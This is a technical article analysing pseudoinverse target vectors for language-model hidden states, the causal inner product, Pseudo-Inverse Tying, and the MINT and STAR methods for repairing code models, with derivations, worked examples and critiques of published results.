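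These two states have very different lengths, so we rescale one of them to compare their directions. Multiplying s_1 by 12 gives (1, 3), which has the same length as u_1. The last row of the table adds a third state of that length, in the direction of u_1 − u_2.

| Hidden state | Direction | Logits of tokens 1 to 4 | Margin over token 2 | Probability of token 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | u_1 | 10, 8, −8, −10 | 2 | 0.881 |
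| (1, 3) | s_1 | 6, 0, 0, −6 | 6 | 0.995 |
| (0, 3.16) | u_1 − u_2 | 3.16, −3.16, 3.16, −3.16 | 6.32 | 0.499 |

The direction u_1 raises token 1's logit more than any other direction does, but it also raises token 2's logit by most of that amount, because their output vectors share a large first coordinate. The target s_1 mostly uses the second coordinate, where the two tokens differ, and triples token 1's margin over token 2. The direction u_1 − u_2 gives the largest possible margin over token 2 but doesn't account for the other tokens, so token 3 ties with token 1.

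This advantage depends on the arrangement of the tokens. Suppose we add a fifth token with output vector (2, 1.1). The hidden state (0, 1) ranks it first, giving it a logit of 1.1 and every other token a logit of at most 1. But its pseudoinverse target, about (0.039, 0.195), ranks it below token 1, with a logit of 0.29 compared to 0.31. This can happen because a least-squares fit counts the error on every token equally and doesn't take into account which token ranks first.

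### Length and confidence

Gu and colleagues treat the one-hot vector as logits because softmax preserves order, but softmax does not turn one-hot logits into a confident prediction. With CodeLlama's 32,016 tokens, a logit of 1 for token t and 0 for the rest gives t a probability of e/(e + 32,015), or about 0.000085, compared with 0.000031 if all tokens were equally likely. In practice, s_t produces a logit of only about 0.13 for t, which lowers the probability to about 0.000035.

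For token t to reach a probability of one half, its logit would have to exceed a typical logit by log 32,015, or about 10.4. That takes a hidden state about 80 times as long as s_t, assuming the logits of similar tokens don't also rise too far.

In practice, the final normalisation sets this length, so only the direction of a target matters. Adding an RMSNorm with γ = 1 to the four-token model rescales s_1 to about (0.45, 1.34). The logits become 2.68, 0, 0 and −2.68, and the probability of token 1 rises from 0.39 to 0.88. With the same normalisation, u_1 gives token 1 a probability of 0.71.

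The vector s_t is a target for the hidden state after normalisation. To use it as a raw hidden state in a model with RMSNorm, one must first divide it entry by entry by the learned vector γ. Numerical problems can also arise, because a target can depend heavily on directions in which the token output vectors barely vary and which the model's own hidden states seldom use. The remedies for small singular values from the first section apply here too.

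### Cosines in place of logits

Gu and colleagues also propose computing each token's logit as the cosine similarity between the hidden state and s_t, then applying softmax to the V cosines. They argue that this has the same effect as multiplying by U, because earlier work found that transformer hidden states are locally isotropic, which means that a step of a given length in any direction changes the meaning by about the same amount.

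The algebra does not support an exact equivalence. The dot product of h with s_t is

h · s_t = u_t · (UᵀU)⁻¹h

which is the logit of token t at a different hidden state, (UᵀU)⁻¹h. The two rankings are guaranteed to agree if UᵀU is a multiple of the identity matrix. The cosine also divides by the length of s_t, so the targets would all have to be equally long.

For the hidden state (0.5, 1) in the four-token model, the logits are 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, and the cosines are 0.99, −0.71, 0.71 and −0.99. Token 1 is first by either measure, but token 2 is second by logit and token 3 is second by cosine. With the fifth token included, the top token can differ too. At h = s_5, token 5 has a cosine of 1, the highest possible value, but token 1 has the highest logit.

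Cosines also depend on the choice of coordinates. When U becomes U S and h becomes S⁻¹h, as in the second section, s_t becomes S⁻¹s_t, so the targets transform the same way as the hidden states. But this change can alter the angle between a hidden state and a target unless S only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales. Two models with identical predictions can therefore have different cosine logits.

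### Results on text classification

The experiments used these cosines to adapt models to eight classification datasets, each with two to eight labels, such as news topics, emotions or question types. Ordinary in-context learning puts a few labelled examples into the prompt. The new method uses a prompt without examples and passes the last hidden state through a small neural network, trained to move it towards the target of the correct label word. The language model's weights stay fixed. A third method, kNN prompting, compares the model's output probabilities with those stored for labelled examples.

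The scores below are averages over the datasets, using accuracy or F1 depending on whether the classes were balanced.

| Method | All ten models | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-context learning | 0.437 | 0.636 | 0.240 |
| kNN prompting | 0.614 | 0.754 | 0.231 |
| Semantic bases | 0.767 | 0.781 | 0.720 |

The average gain over kNN prompting is 15 points, but much of it comes from the two Gemma models, where both of the other methods failed almost completely. On Gemma-2-9B, those methods scored 0.25 on a dataset with four balanced classes and 0.50 on two datasets with two balanced classes each, the same scores expected from random guessing. Without the Gemma models, the average gain is about 7.5 points.

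In-context learning is also a weak comparison for a method that trains a network on the full training set for 100 epochs. IA³, a fine-tuning method that learns only scaling factors, is a closer comparison. On Llama-3-8B, IA³ scored higher than the trained network on all eight datasets, with an average of 0.850, although it took 3.6 hours per dataset compared with 2.3 for the network.

Gu and colleagues tested the claimed equivalence by replacing the cosines with ordinary logits, first only at test time and then only while training the small network. The average score on Llama-3-8B was 0.781 with cosines throughout, 0.782 with ordinary logits at test time and 0.783 with ordinary logits in training. They call this almost equivalent, but concede that the two calculations are "not strictly equivalent" and that cosine similarity may not be the best measure.

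The test is lenient because it only checks which of a few labels scores highest, after training has moved the hidden states towards the correct label. It gives little information about the order of the other tokens in the vocabulary. Training with ordinary logits worked just as well, which suggests that the trained network, not the pseudoinverse, produced most of the gain.

The one large difference came when Gu and colleagues applied an exponential function to the scores before computing the training loss. The average fell to 0.235 with ordinary logits but stayed at 0.779 with cosines. They attribute this to the cosines being "disentangled", with each score representing one meaning in the hidden space. A simpler explanation is that a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so its exponential lies between 0.37 and 2.7, while the exponential of an ordinary logit can be far larger.

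Training on only the cosine between a hidden state and the correct label's target takes about 25,000 operations, compared with 1.05 billion for multiplying the hidden state by U, and this version scored 0.790. Comparing the hidden state with all 128,256 targets takes about three times as many operations as multiplying by U.

### The causal inner product

A few months earlier, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) had arrived at nearly the same vectors from a different question. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, they asked what it means for a model to represent a concept, such as male versus female, as a direction. They found two such directions. The first is the difference between token output vectors, such as u_queen − u_king, which should be roughly parallel to u_woman − u_man. The second is the difference between hidden states for texts that differ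 only in the concept, such as "She is the monarch of England" and "He is the monarch of England".

The first direction measures the concept, since its dot product with h determines how much more likely "queen" is than "king". Adding the second direction to a hidden state changes the concept, which should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting unrelated choices, such as whether the word is English or French. Park and colleagues looked for a way to compute the second direction from the first because it is hard to find pairs of texts that differ in only one concept.

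They use an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Any symmetric positive definite matrix M defines one, aᵀM b, which is the ordinary dot product when M is the identity. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as sex and language can. They call an inner product causal if it makes the token directions of every such pair orthogonal. Given enough separable concepts, they prove that multiplying a concept's token direction by the M of a causal inner product gives its hidden-state direction.

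To find M, they assume that knowing one concept for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary gives no information about a separable one. Whether a random word is French, for instance, does not reveal whether it refers to a woman. If g and g′ are the token directions of two separable concepts, the assumption makes the projections of random token vectors onto M g and M g′ uncorrelated:

gᵀM Σ M g′ = 0

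where Σ is the token covariance. Orthogonality requires gᵀM g′ = 0. The two conditions become the same if M = Σ⁻¹, which is the choice Park and colleagues use. It is not the only one that fits, because their conditions leave d numbers free, and they say that they have no principle for fixing them.

### The link between the two

Let ū be the average token output vector and subtract it from every row of U, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the centred matrix U_c, the token covariance is

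Σ = U_cᵀU_c / V

as Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, also write it. Computing the pseudoinverse targets from U_c therefore gives

s_t = (U_cᵀU_c)⁻¹(u_t − ū) = Σ⁻¹(u_t − ū)/V

and when we subtract the targets of two tokens, ū drops out:

s_a − s_b = Σ⁻¹(u_a − u_b)/V

So the difference between two pseudoinverse targets points in exactly the direction that the causal inner product pairs with the token difference. Neither paper contains this derivation, which only requires Σ to be invertible. Without centring, the least-squares fit also penalises a shift common to all logits, even though such a shift has no effect on the predictions. The two directions then generally differ.

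The four tokens can stand for "reine", "roi", "queen" and "king", in that order, which are the words in one of Park and colleagues' examples. The first coordinate then separates French from English, and the second separates female from male. A change of coordinates can turn the output vectors into (3, 4), (3, 2), (−3, −2) and (−3, −4), and the hidden state (h_1, h_2) into (h_1 − h_2, h_2), without changing any logits.

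In the new coordinates, u_queen − u_king is (0, 2). Adding this vector to a hidden state changes the four logits by 8, 4, −4 and −8. This makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but it also strongly favours the French words. The inverse covariance has rows (10/9, −1) and (−1, 1), so Σ⁻¹ maps (0, 2) to (−2, 2). Adding (−2, 2) instead changes the logits by 2, −2, 2 and −2, which favours the female words equally in both languages.

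The direction is useful whether or not models represent concepts this way. Among all changes to the hidden state that raise z_a − z_b by a given amount, the multiple of Σ⁻¹(u_a − u_b) has the smallest variance of logit changes across the vocabulary. This follows from the same Lagrange calculation as ROME's update. For a small change, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its current probability. Σ weights all tokens equally, so it is the right matrix when the model assigns every token the same probability. When only a few tokens are likely, the covariance of those tokens' vectors matters more, and it changes with context.

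### Evidence from Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested their theory on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 27 concepts defined by word pairs, including verb forms, plurals, countries and capitals, and translations between languages. For each concept, they left out one pair at a time, averaged the differences between the token vectors in the remaining pairs, and checked whether the left-out pair's difference pointed in the same direction as the average. For 26 concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with the average much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

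Under the inner product with M = Σ⁻¹, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. The main exceptions were groups of related concepts, such as the verb forms and the language pairs. In another test, the French-to-Spanish direction, computed only from token vectors, separated the hidden states of French and Spanish Wikipedia texts, whereas the male-to-female direction did not.

Park and colleagues then added multiples of Σ⁻¹g to the last hidden state, where g was the averaged direction from male to female. After "Long live the", the model's top word changed from "king" to "queen", and with the largest multiple "king" dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" over "king" hardly changed. This second result is the informative one, because the odds of "queen" over "king" must rise whenever u_queen − u_king has a positive inner product with g, given that Σ⁻¹ is positive definite and only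 a linear step follows. The experiment does not involve the model's earlier layers, which they leave to future work.

Later work has used the same change of geometry. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes training a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into a few active features, on the token output vectors. Whitening the vectors first, by multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2) to make their covariance the identity matrix, gave interpretable features. Without whitening, the features had no coherent meaning, although this is a judgement from examples. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the causal inner product to put token vectors and hidden states into a shared space.

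### Objections to the geometry

Nguyen and Leng point out that the theory covers only concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. No single token makes a statement untruthful, for example. Pairs can also be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in sex, first letter and rank in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs reduces this ambiguity but doesn't help with concepts that no pair can express. Their own method adds up the differences between hidden states for contrasting prompts. One version first divides each difference by the length of the logit change it causes, ‖U_c Δh‖.

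A more serious objection is to the finding that separable concepts are orthogonal. A follow-up paper by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, used whitened vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3. The blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis and found that words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", showed the same geometry as real categories, and so did animal categories in a model with random, untrained output vectors.

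If the hidden dimension d were at least as large as the vocabulary size V, whitening could make all token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented categories would fit the theory. In a real model, V is larger than d, but random vectors in many dimensions are still nearly orthogonal. The typical cosine between two of them is about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for Llama 2 7B, where d is 4,096. A small inner product between two concept vectors is therefore weak evidence that the geometry reflects the concepts' meaning.

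This undermines the evidence from orthogonality, but not the evidence from word pairs. In a random output matrix, u_queen − u_king would not tend to align with u_woman − u_man, so the agreement among word pairs reflects something learned. The groups of related concepts are harder to interpret, because concepts such as "French to German" and "French to Spanish" probably share many French words, which would produce overlap in any geometry.

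Another objection in the post is that a model can't be steered both ways if the vectors for opposites are orthogonal. This applies to the separate vectors for joy and sadness but not to their difference. If the whitened vectors are orthogonal, adding s_joy − s_sadness still raises the logit of "joy" and lowers that of "sadness", and subtracting it does the reverse.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make a more general criticism in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which changes of coordinates should leave a result intact. A probe w that reads a property from a hidden state h and a vector v added to h may both be lists of d numbers, but they change differently with the coordinates. If h becomes A h, then v becomes A v, while w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to give the same reading. They prove that no fixed rule except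 the zero map turns probes into added vectors consistently under all such changes. An inner product can turn one into the other, but a fixed inner product does so consistently only under rotations and reflections.

By this standard, adding u_t to a hidden state is questionable because u_t is a probe, and the result depends on the coordinates, as the "queen" and "king" example showed. The targets do not have this problem, because Σ is computed from U and changes with it, so Σ⁻¹(u_a − u_b) transforms in the same way as the hidden states when the coordinates change. Yao and colleagues do not rule out such a link between probes and hidden states, but they would require anyone using it to state it as part of the claim. Their objection does apply to the cosine logits, which combine a coordinate-independent target with a coordinate-dependent angle.

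*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also questions whether "hypothesis" is the right word, since a substantial share of the papers it covers assume linearity to justify tools such as probes and steering vectors.

### Pseudo-Inverse Tying

In most models, s_t is something an outside observer computes after training. Pseudo-Inverse Tying, which Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, introduced in February 2026, makes it the model's own input embedding, in place of the u_t that ordinary weight tying uses. The new method builds both U and E from a shared V-by-d matrix Z, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles, and a symmetric positive definite d-by-d matrix T:

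U = Z T,  E = T⁻¹Zᵀ

Since ZᵀZ is the identity, UᵀU = T² and (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ = T⁻¹Zᵀ, so E = U⁺. Column t of E, the embedding of token t, is s_t. Also, E U = I, so applying U to a hidden state and then E to the resulting logits recovers the original hidden state.

The construction also changes the direct path from the current token to the next-token logits. The matrix U E is now Z Zᵀ, which equals the projection UU⁺. Its diagonal entries are the c_t, so with the normalisation scale fixed, a token raises its own logit by at most 1 instead of by ‖u_t‖². The matrix is still symmetric, as it is under ordinary tying. (Both points follow from the formulas and are not in the paper.)

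To start from an existing model, the method splits the embedding matrix into an orthonormal part, which becomes Z, and a d-by-d part that contains the scaling. For a new model, Z starts random. By default, Z then stays frozen, and training adjusts only T and the layers. The method stores T as the product of a triangular matrix and its transpose, which keeps T invertible and avoids computing a pseudoinverse.

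The experiments compared this with ordinary tying in small models, using final training loss as the main measure.

| Training | Model | Ordinary tying | Pseudo-Inverse Tying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continued | Granite 4 350M Base | 3.482 | 2.760 |
| Continued | Granite 4 350M Instruct | 3.527 | 2.636 |
| Continued | Qwen3 0.6B Base | 3.526 | 3.336 |
| Continued | Qwen3 0.6B Instruct | 3.539 | 3.237 |
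| Continued | Cerebras-GPT 256M | 2.311 | 2.304 |
| Continued | Cerebras-GPT 590M | 3.523 | 3.714 |
| Continued | Cerebras-GPT 1.3B | 3.025 | 2.821 |
| From scratch | Llama-like 0.3B | 2.875 | 3.915 |
| From scratch | Llama-like 0.6B | 3.599 | 4.027 |
| From scratch | Llama-like 1.2B | 2.907 | 4.174 |

When training continued from an existing model, the new method ended with a lower loss in six of seven cases and took about as long. When training started from scratch, it did much worse every time. Gu and colleagues suggest that the constraint is too strict while a model is still forming its representations. If these runs used the default setting, a more specific explanation is that the token table was random and never trained, so the model could only stretch and mix its dimensions through T and could not move one token's vector independently of the others.

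With both methods, the 256-million-parameter Cerebras-GPT ended with a much lower loss than the versions two and five times its size, although larger models normally do better on the same data. Something other than the tying method, perhaps the learning rate, seems to have affected these runs, and it could also affect the comparison between the two methods.

The paper's measurements of misalignment are also puzzling. Gu and colleagues extract the orthonormal parts of the embedding matrix and the output matrix and compare them. With ordinary tying, the two matrices contain the same numbers, so the difference should be zero. The paper reports cosine distances between 0.008 and 0.124 for the tied models and does not explain why they are nonzero. These distances do not measure how far the tied matrices are from satisfying E U = I, a condition that E = Uᵀ generally fails.

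Gu and colleagues expected small weight updates to work more predictably when the input and output vectors match. They fine-tuned the Cerebras and Llama-like models on programming and mathematics problems with LoRA, which trains low-rank weight changes. Pseudo-Inverse Tying scored 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons that started from the continued models, but 0.4 to 0.7 points lower in all 12 that started from the models trained from scratch. They did not test edits to individual facts or tokens in these runs.

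## From a wanted logit change to a weight change: MINT and STAR, 2023 to 2025

A pseudoinverse target specifies what the last hidden state should be, but not which weight change would produce it. Jian Gu and colleagues at Monash University, who defined the targets, built two methods for computing that change in models that write code: MINT in December 2023 and STAR in March 2025.

MINT and STAR address a task called language-model repair. The task starts from one wrong prediction, where the reference answer continues with token t but the model gives another token b the highest logit. For example, a code model may give "return" the highest logit where the program needs "break". A repair should raise t's logit above b's while changing few weights and using few examples. ROME and MEMIT don't fit this task well because they take their key from the subject of a factual sentence, and code that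 needs a "break" has no such subject. They also need a large text sample to estimate C. MINT and STAR need neither a subject nor that sample, but they leave out C, and this omission matters.

### How MINT patches a neuron

*Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) describes MINT, a method that changes one neuron output vector w_i at a time. MINT first scores each feed-forward neuron by combining its activation with a gradient. A high score means the neuron contributes a lot to the wrong token. The ten highest-scoring neurons become candidates.

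MINT then computes one direction from the pseudoinverse targets of the two tokens,

s_Δ = (s_t − s_b) / ‖s_t − s_b‖

and proposes a new output vector for each candidate:

w_i′ = (w_i + α s_Δ) / (1 + α)

For each neuron, the coefficient α is the smallest value that maximises the probability of token t. MINT then tests each patch, measures how far it closes the gap between the probabilities of b and t, and prioritises the neurons that close it most. If t still doesn't rank first, MINT patches another neuron, up to a limit of five. If five patches aren't enough, it restores the old weights and leaves the error uncorrected.

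The formula has some consequences that the paper does not spell out. Subtracting w_i from w_i′ and multiplying by the activation k_i shows that the block's output changes by

k_i · α/(1 + α) · (s_Δ − w_i)

So a patch also removes part of what the neuron did before. It affects every input on which the neuron is active, regardless of the rest of the key. If k_i is negative, the s_Δ term pushes the hidden state away from the target, which shows up only in the trial run.

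On all three models tested, repairs using s_t alone carried over less often to related prompts, and disturbed unrelated ones more, than repairs using both tokens. We would expect this from the algebra, since s_t raises the logit of t but does nothing specific to lower that of b.

### Does the direction hold in the middle layers?

The vector s_t − s_b is a difference between last-layer states, but MINT patches neurons in other layers too. Gu and colleagues assume that the matching difference in a middle layer is the last-layer difference after some unknown scaling, which they remove by normalising. This works if the scaling is multiplication by a positive number, but not if the later layers rotate the hidden state or stretch some directions more than others.

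We can state the condition with the Jacobian J of the last hidden state with respect to the state at the patched layer. Adding a small vector x at that layer changes the last hidden state by Jx. To change it by s_Δ, x would have to be J⁻¹s_Δ, if J is invertible. MINT adds s_Δ itself, which moves the last hidden state in the direction of s_Δ only if s_Δ is an eigenvector of J with a positive eigenvalue. The same condition applies to MEMIT when it divides a residual among several layers.

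In the rotation example from the third section, the middle state (1, −0.5) becomes (0.5, 1) at the top, and token 1 leads token 2 by 2. MINT's direction for promoting token 2 is (0, −1). Adding it to the middle state gives (1.5, 1) at the top, so token 1 still leads by 2. Adding (−1, 0) instead would produce a tie.

Later work by the same group does little to support the assumption. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2024) state in *A Semantic-Aware Layer-Freezing Approach to Computation-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Language Models* that semantic bases exist only at the embedding layer and the last layer, because computing them requires a matrix linked to the vocabulary. They nevertheless compare the hidden state at every layer with the last-layer target. They justify this with Belrose and colleagues' finding that readings from successive layers converge on the final prediction, but those readings come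 from the tuned lens, which learns a separate change of coordinates for each layer. Gu, Chen and colleagues also warn that vectors in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly orthogonal, so cosine similarity may not be the best measure of distance to a target.

Measurements on other models suggest that middle layers use directions rather different from the token output vectors. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) computes steering directions as differences between the average hidden states for two tools. The component of such a direction parallel to the output vector of the target tool's first token is only 7 to 17% as long as the full direction. This shows that one can read little of an effective direction off U. It doesn't refute MINT, which uses s_t rather than u_t, and the theory behind the causal inner product even predicts that hidden-state differences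 need not align with the token output vectors.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied weight changes that training had made. Reinforcement learning had taught Olmo-3-7B to begin its answers to mathematics problems with a paragraph break and "Okay". They took the strongest directions that the changed weights add to the residual stream and multiplied them by U. In layers 3, 7 and 11 of 32, the top tokens were unrelated fragments. Paragraph breaks appeared at layer 15 and "Okay" from layer 19 onward. The early changes may serve some other purpose, but if they help produce "Okay", they do so along directions that U doesn't decode.

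MINT's trial run limits the damage from a bad direction because it measures each patch's effect through all the layers above the patch. This should favour neurons in late layers, where s_Δ is most likely to be right.

### MINT's results

The tests used three tasks in which a model turns an English description into code: lines of Python (CoNaLa), assembly instructions (IA32) and shell commands (TLDR). The baseline was an adapted version of KN, an older method that finds neurons associated with an answer and doubles their activations. The main score, exact match, is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. On CoNaLa, CodeLlama-7B's score rose from 0.773 to 0.797 with KN and to 0.885 with MINT. On TLDR, it rose from 0.580 to 0.624 with KN and to 0.809 with MINT. MINT needed one neuron per solved error in every combination of model and task, and took between 12 and 32 seconds.

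These scores come from the same examples that MINT had repaired. Gu and colleagues defend this by analogy with program repair, where a patched program should pass the test it failed before. Reusing the examples is a reasonable way to check that the repair took effect, but it can't show whether the model has become better at writing code.

The benchmark for side effects has 450 short prompts covering 15 kinds of error. Each repair was tested on 9 related prompts with the same correct token and 14 unrelated prompts with different correct tokens. Accuracy on the related prompts changed by 27 percentage points for CodeLlama-7B, 48 for StarCoder2-3B and 68 for CodeGen-2B. On the unrelated prompts, it changed by 5, 6 and 16 points. Leaving out the coefficient α made the patches larger, which increased the accuracy changes on both sets of prompts for every model.

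### STAR's linear inverse problem

STAR, for Semantic Targeting for Analytical Repair, computes a change for the whole matrix W. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, describe it as a route from logits to representations to parameters. The wanted logits determine a change in the hidden state, and that determines a change in the weights. The first step gives s_Δ again. For the second, they write v · W_Δ = s_Δ with vectors as rows, where v is the vector that enters W. In the notation used here it is the key k, and the equation becomes

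ΔW k = s_Δ

They solve it by least squares, minimising ‖ΔW k − s_Δ‖². With one example, this criterion doesn't select a solution, because infinitely many matrices reach an error of zero, just as infinitely many satisfy ROME's constraint. Standard least-squares routines return the solution with the smallest entries, which is

ΔW = s_Δ kᵀ / ‖k‖²

This rank-one update is ROME's formula with s_Δ as the residual and the identity in place of C, though the paper does not make this comparison. On another key k′, it adds s_Δ times kᵀk′/‖k‖², so its side effects depend on the unweighted dot product of the two keys. Unlike ROME, it doesn't discount what k has in common with ordinary keys.

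The worked edit from the fourth section shows the connection. There W was the identity, the key was (1, 1), and the aim was to make token 2 overtake token 1. The direction s_Δ is (0, −1), so the solution has rows (0, 0) and (−0.5, −0.5). Adding it to W once ties the two tokens. Adding it twice gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the same matrix that example gave without C.

To correct several errors at once, we put the keys in the columns of K and the directions in the columns of S. The smallest least-squares solution is then S K⁺, which has the form of the linear associative memory from the fourth section.

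### Signs from the gradient, sizes from the target

If STAR simply added this solution to W, it would inherit MINT's problem with middle layers. Instead, it uses the solution to guide gradient descent. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. In each step, Algorithm 1 of the paper compares the signs of G and ΔW entry by entry, multiplies ΔW by the result, and subtracts a multiple of the product:

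F = sign(G) ⊙ sign(ΔW)

W ← W − η (ΔW ⊙ F)

An entry of ΔW times its own sign is its absolute value. The product therefore simplifies to

ΔW ⊙ F = |ΔW| ⊙ sign(G)

and the sign of ΔW drops out. Every weight moves in the direction that the gradient dictates. The pseudoinverse targets only decide how far it moves.

This agrees with one passage in the paper, which describes the method as combining the signs of gradients with the magnitudes of the computed solution. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that the update steers the hidden state towards the correct token's target. STAR also defines s_Δ as the wrong token's target minus the correct one's, the reverse of MINT's order, and in one place adds the solution to W, which would promote the wrong token. This inconsistency doesn't affect Algorithm 1, because the cancellation makes either order give the same update.

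For a single example whose gradient comes from one position, G is an outer product δkᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the block's output. Substituting this and the rank-one solution gives a step of

−η (|s_Δ| ⊙ sign(δ)) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

The paper doesn't include this derivation. To first order, one step changes the loss by −η Σ_i |s_Δ,i| |δ_i|, which can't be positive. A small enough step therefore never increases the loss at any layer, even where s_Δ points the wrong way, but MINT's direction doesn't guarantee this.

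Dividing by ‖k‖² also helps control the size of the edit. An ordinary gradient step changes the block's output for k by −η‖k‖²δ, so its effect depends on the lengths of the key and the gradient, which vary between layers and models. A STAR step changes that output by a vector of length η.

It is less clear how much the targets themselves contribute. In the rotation example, the first coordinate of |s_Δ| is zero, so STAR can't move the one coordinate that would close the gap between tokens 1 and 2. Real targets have thousands of nonzero entries, so some of the step will nearly always help. Suppose the entries of s_Δ and δ behave like independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero, so that the target contains no information about the gradient. The cosine between STAR's step and the steepest descent direction would still be about 2/π, or 0.64. If all entries of the step had the same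 size, the cosine would be about 0.80.

A fair test of the targets would therefore compare STAR with steps of equal size for every weight, or with the same step sizes shuffled among the weights. The experiments compare it only with MINT and SGD (plain gradient descent). Gu and colleagues argue that equal steps ignore differences in confidence between directions, and they plot one loss surface on which STAR reaches a loss of about 0.09 and SGD stops at 0.18. That plot has only two adjustable directions, so it is weak evidence of how STAR performs on a matrix with millions of entries.

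### Results on code generation

The STAR experiments reused the three tasks and CodeLlama-7B from the MINT experiments and added two other models. STAR and MINT repaired errors one at a time, and STAR and SGD repaired them in small batches. The table gives exact match on CoNaLa.

| Model | Before | MINT, single | STAR, single | SGD, batch | STAR, batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.766 | 0.825 | 0.947 | 0.909 | 0.949 |
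| StarCoder2-7B | 0.808 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.951 | 0.993 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.950 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

On CodeLlama-7B, STAR beat SGD by 4 percentage points and MINT by 12. On StarCoder2-7B, STAR was no better than MINT on this task when both repaired errors one at a time. On OpenCoder-8B, SGD and STAR tied on this task and nearly tied on the other two.

Gu and colleagues suggest that SGD does better on OpenCoder because a larger vocabulary makes the loss surface smoother. Another possible reason is that gradients and keys differ in size across the three models, since SGD used the same learning rate of 0.01 for all of them. Tuning the learning rate might have reduced STAR's lead on CodeLlama.

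MINT also did much worse here than in its own paper. It raised CodeLlama's exact match on TLDR from 0.557 to 0.657, compared with a rise from 0.580 to 0.809 in the original experiments. The newer experiments used MINT with a factor of 0.01 and at most ten patches to keep parameter changes within ±0.1. If that factor replaced the adaptive α, the comparison probably understates what MINT can do.

STAR took an average of 1.2 seconds to repair one error, and MINT took 2.7. In batches, STAR took 0.64 seconds per error and SGD took 0.36. Batches usually gave better scores as well, because separate repairs interfere with each other. The exception was CodeLlama on IA32, where STAR scored 0.914 when repairing errors one at a time and 0.883 in batches. Gu and colleagues attribute this to computing the solutions for a batch before fixing any of its errors, so the solutions become inaccurate as the weights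 change.

Like MINT's, these scores measure success on the repaired examples themselves. They also seem to come from teacher forcing, since in a printed example the unrepaired StarCoder2-7B begins a shell command with "q" where "s" is correct, and then continues with the correct "batch". The same example shows interference. After the model learned to write "job" instead of "script" near the end of the command, it also wrote "job" earlier, where "path" was correct.

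The 450-prompt benchmark better shows what else changed. Its scores measure how far a repair shifts the gap between the probabilities of the repaired token and the model's top token. A higher generalisation score means a larger shift on related prompts, and a higher specificity score means a smaller shift on unrelated ones. Each cell lists generalisation, then specificity.

| Method | CodeLlama-7B | StarCoder2-7B | OpenCoder-8B |
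| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MINT | 0.007 / 0.993 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.001 / 1.000 |
| SGD | 0.988 / 0.039 | 0.959 / 0.336 | 0.904 / 0.525 |
| STAR | 0.925 / 0.114 | 0.929 / 0.683 | 0.378 / 0.891 |
| STAR, selected layers | 0.459 / 0.586 | 0.836 / 0.739 | 0.054 / 0.971 |

With the settings used here, MINT changed almost nothing beyond the repaired prompt, while STAR changed too much on CodeLlama. If a specificity of 1 means no change, which would fit MINT's scores, then STAR's 0.114 means that the gap on unrelated prompts moved by 0.89 on average, nearly as much as on related ones. The repaired token seems to have become likely almost everywhere, so the model could be badly damaged despite an exact match of 0.949 on the repaired examples.

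Restricting the repair to selected layers helped on CodeLlama but removed most of the generalisation on OpenCoder. STAR chooses layers by switching off each one in turn and ranking them by how much the loss changes. A version that patched far fewer neurons had generalisation scores below 0.02 on all three models. This could happen if STAR computes the rank-one solution for all neurons but applies only some of its columns, because the output then changes by only a fraction of s_Δ, equal to the patched neurons' share of ‖k‖². The paper doesn't say whether STAR recomputes the solution for the selected neurons.

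### The complete inverse problem for a last-layer edit

MINT and STAR specify a vector s_Δ, but the repair needs only one number, the difference between two logits. At the last layer we can solve for that number directly, and the solution shows what each method leaves out. None of the papers contains the following derivation. It ignores the final normalisation, but if σ is fixed, we can fold γ and σ into U.

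Let a = u_t − u_b, and let m be the amount by which the edit should raise z_t − z_b for the key k. (In this subsection, m no longer stands for the number of neurons.) The requirement is

aᵀ ΔW k = m

On an ordinary key x, the edit changes the logits by U ΔW x. A shift common to all tokens has no effect, so the relevant disturbance is the variance of these changes over the vocabulary, (ΔW x)ᵀ Σ (ΔW x). Averaging over ordinary keys gives

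tr(Σ ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

Minimising this with one Lagrange multiplier gives Σ ΔW C = c a kᵀ for some number c. Multiplying by the two inverses and choosing c to meet the requirement, we get

ΔW = m Σ⁻¹a (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((aᵀΣ⁻¹a)(kᵀC⁻¹k))

The edit again has rank one. Its output side depends only on the tokens, and its key side depends only on the text. The remaining disturbance is m² / ((aᵀΣ⁻¹a)(kᵀC⁻¹k)), which is small when the two tokens differ in directions where few other tokens vary, and when the key is unusual.

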